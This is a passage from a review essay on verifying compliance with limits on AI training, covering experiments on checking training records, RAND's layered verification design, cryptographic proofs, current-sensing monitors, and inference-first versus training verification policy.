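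Here H is the hash function, d₁ to d_a are the data points, and ∘ means joining one code to the next. The Prover chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document gives an entirely different order, which would no longer fit the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints. The Prover also cannot tailor documents to particular weights, because it has to fix the documents before it knows the weights.

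### What the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose makers had released the exact order of the training data. On average, the models had memorised each segment of data most strongly at the checkpoint immediately after they trained on it. This pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for a scheme aimed at the largest ones. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

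They then simulated several kinds of cheating on GPT-2:

| What the Prover does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two different runs | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of the segments before the join |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The usual memorisation is missing, even in a 1% sample of the data |
| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of the claimed data | The test for skipped data, again with a 1% sample |
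| Secretly adds data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which the Verifier confirms by repeating the segment |

The last case matters most for rules about dangerous data, and it is the one where the memorisation test doesn't help, because the Verifier cannot test for documents it does not know about. In the experiments, the Prover added either 50% more web text or 5% of programming code to one segment, and repeating the segment exposed both additions. However, a Prover who also skipped some of the declared data could keep the change in the weights at its normal size. The size of the change would then give the Verifier no reason to repeat that segment, although the test for skipped data might. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

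The new tests take as little as 1.3% of the original training run's compute when the Verifier samples 1% of the data. That figure excludes repeating segments of the run, which is the only way to confirm that a Prover added data. Repeating one of GPT-2's 18 segments would take about 5.6% of the run's compute, though segments would be shorter if the developer saved checkpoints more often.

Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristic and do not prove that the tests would stop an unknown attack. Small changes to the weights could still insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), and a Prover might disguise a suspicious jump by misreporting how far it let each step move the weights. The Verifier also sees the secret data, code and weights, so rivals would still need a trusted cluster. All the data must exist before training starts, although the method can handle large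 new datasets that arrive one after another by making a new seed for each. It cannot handle reinforcement learning, in which the model generates data as it trains.

### Dishonest code

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, pointed out that a Prover might submit dishonest code instead of dishonest data. The code could overwrite the weights with numbers that the Prover had calculated beforehand and hidden in the "training data". A Verifier who repeated a segment with this code would get exactly the expected result.

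Their remedy is to make the Prover submit its code in separate parts that follow the normal steps of training. One part runs the model and measures the loss, another calculates how each weight affects the loss, and a third updates the weights. The Verifier connects the parts itself and keeps them isolated, so that none can pass hidden information to another. It can also replace the second part with a version it knows to be correct. The Prover then has far fewer places to hide a trick. The main one left is the part that runs the model, so the Verifier can concentrate on examining that.

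Baker and colleagues also question Shavit's assumption that the Prover can use as much computing as it likes to fake a record. If inspectors can account for nearly all the computing that the Prover's chips do, the Prover will have little left for making a fake. This would make the problem more like Proof-of-Learning, which is easier. But the Prover could report work that its chips never did and use the time for something else, so the Verifier would also have to check for padded or duplicated jobs. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of checks would rule out every fake, and that researchers have done few experiments.

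### Repeating training exactly

Hardware noise leaves some room for cheating, because the Verifier has to accept any result within the tolerance ε. The noise arises because chips round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change between runs. RAND's paper suggests either removing this variation or measuring it well enough to tell it apart from cheating. In some of the 2023 experiments, the noise was already small compared with the effects of cheating.

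Removing the noise now adds fairly little training time in simple cases. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the added time for exact repetition at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Removing the noise is much harder when developers split individual layers across several chips, as they often do with large models. The existing settings that make this kind of training repeatable reduce communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this slowdown.

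### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. It proves mathematically that somebody carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. In 2023 Shavit rejected such proofs for training because they could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights.

Such proofs have since become much more practical for inference, the running of a finished model. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic presented FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular response (Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026)). The model's owner commits to its weights, then produces a proof for each response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model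 with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU could prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. But FlashProve doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and a proof of training would also have to cover how every update was calculated and applied. An earlier system, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of retraining on a model with 13 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and a full training run has many thousands of steps.

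Proving only a random sample of training steps would greatly reduce the computation needed. If a proof of training took 72 times as much computation as the training itself, which nobody has yet achieved for a large run, proving one step in a hundred would take 72% as much computation as the run, and one in a thousand about 7%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design of this kind in June 2026. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and training specification before the run, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Auditors would attach devices to the network to record hashes of what the machines send one another. They could then challenge the developer on any step, and the developer would repeat that step on its own chips and prove that the results matched all these hashes.

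They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The estimate covers the changes to the training run but not the cost of making the proofs. Nobody has built the system. They list 13 open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. Under this design, rivals would not have to agree on a trusted cluster, but they would still have to trust the devices on the network. The design does not yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

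### The gap for reinforcement learning

The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers typically use it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of existing data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that pre-training was still the largest single block of computing in frontier training, but that reinforcement learning had become "increasingly load-bearing" for what the best models can do. A Verifier who could check only pre-training would therefore cover much of the computing but miss a stage that may add the most dangerous abilities.

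A developer can record the answers that its model generates, so a Verifier can still repeat segments of reinforcement learning. But the Verifier can no longer be sure that only the recorded data would have led to the same weights. The developer knows the current weights when it produces each new batch of data, so it could train secretly on forbidden material and then invent a batch of "answers" that appears to lead to the same result.

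Baker and colleagues think a Verifier might close this gap by checking how the Prover generated the data, for example by examining the program that produced it. During the run, the Verifier could also supply a random number that changes the model's later answers, which would prove that the Prover had not prepared those answers in advance. The 2023 experiments did not test either suggestion.

On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verification were not ready to deploy. The same day, Lui (2026) wrote in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that interest in verifying inference first was growing, and called verifying training "arguably more technically demanding".

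## Tests of the assumptions and later designs, 2023 to 2026

Shavit published his design to give other researchers something specific to criticise, and hoped it would start a cycle of feedback and counter-proposals. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* traces the field to a 2020 paper by researchers from industry, universities and think tanks, published a month before GPT-3. Within four months of publishing his own design, Shavit had tested some of the record checks with Choi and Duvenaud. Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim, whom he thanked for their advice, co-wrote RAND's 2025 paper on verification with two others. By May 2026, a workshop on the subject had drawn more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

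### Do the most capable models still need the largest runs?

The scheme rests on two assumptions about computing. One is that the most capable models, which Shavit takes to be the most dangerous, will keep needing very large training runs. He acknowledged "intense disagreement" about this in 2023. Many recent breakthroughs supported the assumption because they had come from larger models or more data, both of which take more computation, and some abilities, such as reasoning in written steps, seemed to appear only at the largest scale. AI companies were also spending more on chips, which suggested that insiders expected the trend to continue. But a small model could often match a large one at a single narrow task, and better algorithms kept reducing the computation needed for any given ability. Shavit's fallback was to tighten enforcement gradually to cover smaller runs.

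The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about 36 and 115 times as much as Chinchilla. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) includes these estimates and reports that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5 times a year, while the computing that a dollar buys grows 1.37 times. Together these rates imply that runs grow almost five times larger every year. But GPT-5 came out nearly two and a half years after GPT-4 and used only about three times as much computation. Other developers may have kept pace with the trend, but GPT-5 was evidently able to be one of the leading models of 2025 without doing so.

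Figures from Anthropic are consistent with this. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOPs, and many considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. backslashN calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

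By Shavit's standards, a run of 10^26 FLOPs is still easy to find. It would occupy about 38,600 H100 chips at full speed for a month. If the world's chips equalled 20 million H100s, his formula would call for about 15,000 chip inspections a year. That would take 15 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year, as he guessed.

Rahman cites an estimate that pre-training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could get the same ability from about 10^25 FLOPs after two years and 10^24 after four. Even if nobody built another chip, the Verifier would need about 150 inspectors after two years and 1,500 after four. Shavit's fallback could therefore work for a few years before it became very expensive. That may still be worth having, since he argues that society most needs time to adapt to new abilities at the frontier.

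Developers can also use more computation on a model after pre-training. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it would leave snapshots on the chips, although the developer's record of it is harder to check. Running a finished model for longer on each problem does not change the weights. Rahman notes that developers can get the effect of a larger training run by using more computation each time the model runs. A limit on training FLOPs is then a weaker guide to what the model can do.

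*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) starts from this point and argues that capability is moving to the stage at which people use a model, because models reason for longer, software lets them work as agents, and compression fits them onto consumer hardware. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling that stage. Fifteen could build on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Rival states therefore have no ready substitute for rules on training, even if training now determines less of what a model can do.

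### Does large-scale training still need data-centre chips?

Shavit also assumes that large runs will continue to need specialised data-centre chips. Nearly all of them did in 2023, mainly for the fast links between the chips. Data-centre chips also use less energy for the same work, and licence terms often bar consumer cards from data centres. Some research had already suggested that large-scale training on consumer chips was possible, though slow and costly.

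Shavit suggests that if that became practical, inspectors could instead search for data centres directly, as the IAEA searches for undeclared nuclear sites, or governments could regulate the high-capacity switches that connect large numbers of chips. It might also be possible to refit consumer chips for logging by permanently attaching each one to a host processor.

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using hardware spread over sites too small to need registration. Rahman recommends tracking chips and setting registration thresholds for a site's memory as well as its processing speed. Governments would support this with whistleblower programmes, inspections of suspected sites, financial investigations and intelligence work. Rahman expects bandwidth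 limits and internet traffic monitoring to be ineffective, which also makes Shavit's idea of regulating switches look less promising.

The simulation extrapolates far beyond existing experiments. The largest published run using the family of methods Rahman models took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, slightly less than Chinchilla. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOPs.

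Even if the finding is right, it weakens rules that register data centres more than it weakens Shavit's design. His inspectors would select individual chips from a register, wherever the chips were, and he says the scheme covers runs split among several data centres. The developers in Rahman's scenarios also still use data-centre chips, so the second assumption has held up better than the first. But a scattered run would be very hard to notice by any other means, so Shavit's scheme depends heavily on the chip register, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips beyond the authorities' reach.

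### Moving the checks off the chip

Shavit's design relies on the chip and on the honesty of its manufacturer. In RAND's 2025 design, Baker and colleagues keep on-chip logging as only one of six layers of verification. They drew on 18 expert interviews and considered how to verify rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, when states are determined to hide violations.

Baker and colleagues think security features in the chip could eventually give the Verifier the clearest view of the chip's work. But a state may not trust the chip's supplier, and owners might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough. Some external devices could be added to chips already in data centres. Engineers could also design these devices for security from the start, whereas a chip also has to be fast.

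| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Distrust of suppliers, and old chips that need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
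| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use, for example, to estimate total computing, while trusted chips check the declared work | It probably needs trusted clusters, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through protected, non-public channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie without being caught |
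| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and computer intrusion | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A full version of each layer would have to show that the declared work obeys the rules and that no undeclared work is happening in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, so using several should protect against the failure of one. Methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but a Prover could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

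The independence has limits, however. The sensors can show that a data centre has done more computing than it declared, but a trusted cluster still has to check the declared work by repeating parts of it, so a Prover who could fake a training transcript in Shavit's scheme might defeat this check too.

Baker and colleagues also consider how to confirm that a factory built a chip to its published design, a gap in Shavit's scheme. An inspector might scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the design, but the RAND paper lists a reliable way to do this as an open research problem. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any mechanism that could also shut down chips or otherwise enforce a rule.

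### An experiment with electric current

Off-chip sensing now has some experimental support. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) asked whether an outsider could detect forbidden training from the current a chip draws. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the changing current inside. Over 23.4 hours, he recorded a GPU's current while the GPU was idle, running models or training them.

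Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, in this case idling and inference. The model flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. He then tried five ways of disguising training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training, including disguised training.

He also ran the model as a continuous monitor. In 188 episodes, the operator tried to hide training by alternating it with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

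One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor and produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. A large training run lasts for weeks, though, so a Verifier does not need an answer in three seconds. It could probably get far fewer false alarms by waiting for a longer pattern of suspicious readings.

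The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trained a model while making it, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal, and could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on the declared work. This would be harder to notice than Kimpson's omission of idling from the recording, which put the monitor in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The Verifier would have to know what the chip was really doing during the recording, which is a smaller version of the problem the sensor is meant to solve.

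Kimpson's monitor also looks for training of any kind. It would suit an agreement that allowed only inference, but would be much less useful for Shavit's rules, which require inspectors to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

### Whether to verify inference or training first

Lui distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification tries to establish that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models, which could support a coordinated pause on training. Training verification checks whether training follows agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOPs, so some training can continue. Shavit's scheme is a form of training verification. He wanted rules to apply only to dangerous models and thought developers should be free to train, and even openly release, many others.

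The best-known plan for starting with inference is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe it in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to control when AI systems reach given levels of capability. Its verification plan would begin with inference only, then move to verified training.

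This order makes technical sense because, if all training is forbidden, the Verifier does not have to work out which data or methods went into it. Even Shavit's chip logs would be easier to use. A chip that runs an approved model should hold that model's unchanged weights, so an inspector could in principle compare a snapshot's hash with the approved one, without needing a training transcript. Progress on proofs of inference, such as Anthropic's FlashProve, also helps with this kind of rule.

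But a ban on training is far more demanding for governments and companies than Shavit's rules. Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she neither rejects the method nor recommends going straight to training verification. Her caution seems right, because a pause that ends in supervised training will eventually require the tools Shavit was looking for. If researchers neglect them in the meantime, governments may have to choose between prolonging the pause and letting training resume without reliable checks.

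*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests using a pause to give that research more time. Data centres could wipe their memory every few minutes so that developers could not save and transfer newly trained weights. Inspectors could also recompute outputs to leave almost no room for hidden messages, which would stop developers from smuggling out data for reinforcement learning. The paper estimates that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. Setting up the measures might take another year, so governments would have about two years to develop better verification. The estimate excludes rapid research by AI systems, which is a large exception for a policy meant to slow AI development.

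According to David (in Somerville), a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites while better tools are developed. Verification would let the data centres operate again, so even a limited tool would help by making an agreement less burdensome to join.

Plan A also depends on the first of Shavit's bets. The post about Anthropic's figures points out that the plan would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than Plan A's authors expected, that assumption will fail sooner. Lower computing needs would also hurt Shavit's scheme, but it does not require anyone to publish algorithms.

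In November the AI Futures Project proposed a more modest first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any restriction on AI research needs this, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would then move computing away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 could delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They consider that insufficient by itself and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement,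 such as Plan A.

An audit of this kind needs less detail than Shavit's inspections because it checks what category of work the chips did, not the contents of each training run. It could also start within one country. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think it may be good to begin with domestic regulation and expand it into international coordination, although in Plan A the international agreement comes first.

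### Political use

Governments have adopted thresholds for training more readily than ways of checking compliance. Rahman recounts that an American executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOPs from October 2023 until January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10^26, with penalties of up to $1 million. These measures resemble the reporting rules that Shavit suggested as one use of his scheme, but they depend on developers to declare their training runs. Rahman objects that a developer who can hide its hardware can also ignore these laws.

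Some people inside the industry also want better checks. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

Shavit had the US-China relationship in mind, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and ten colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that each can check. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November. Shih and colleagues group the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust, a problem Shavit faced with the chip's root of trust and the trusted cluster. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and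 leave the choice of practical arrangements to further research, testing and discussions with public authorities and industry.
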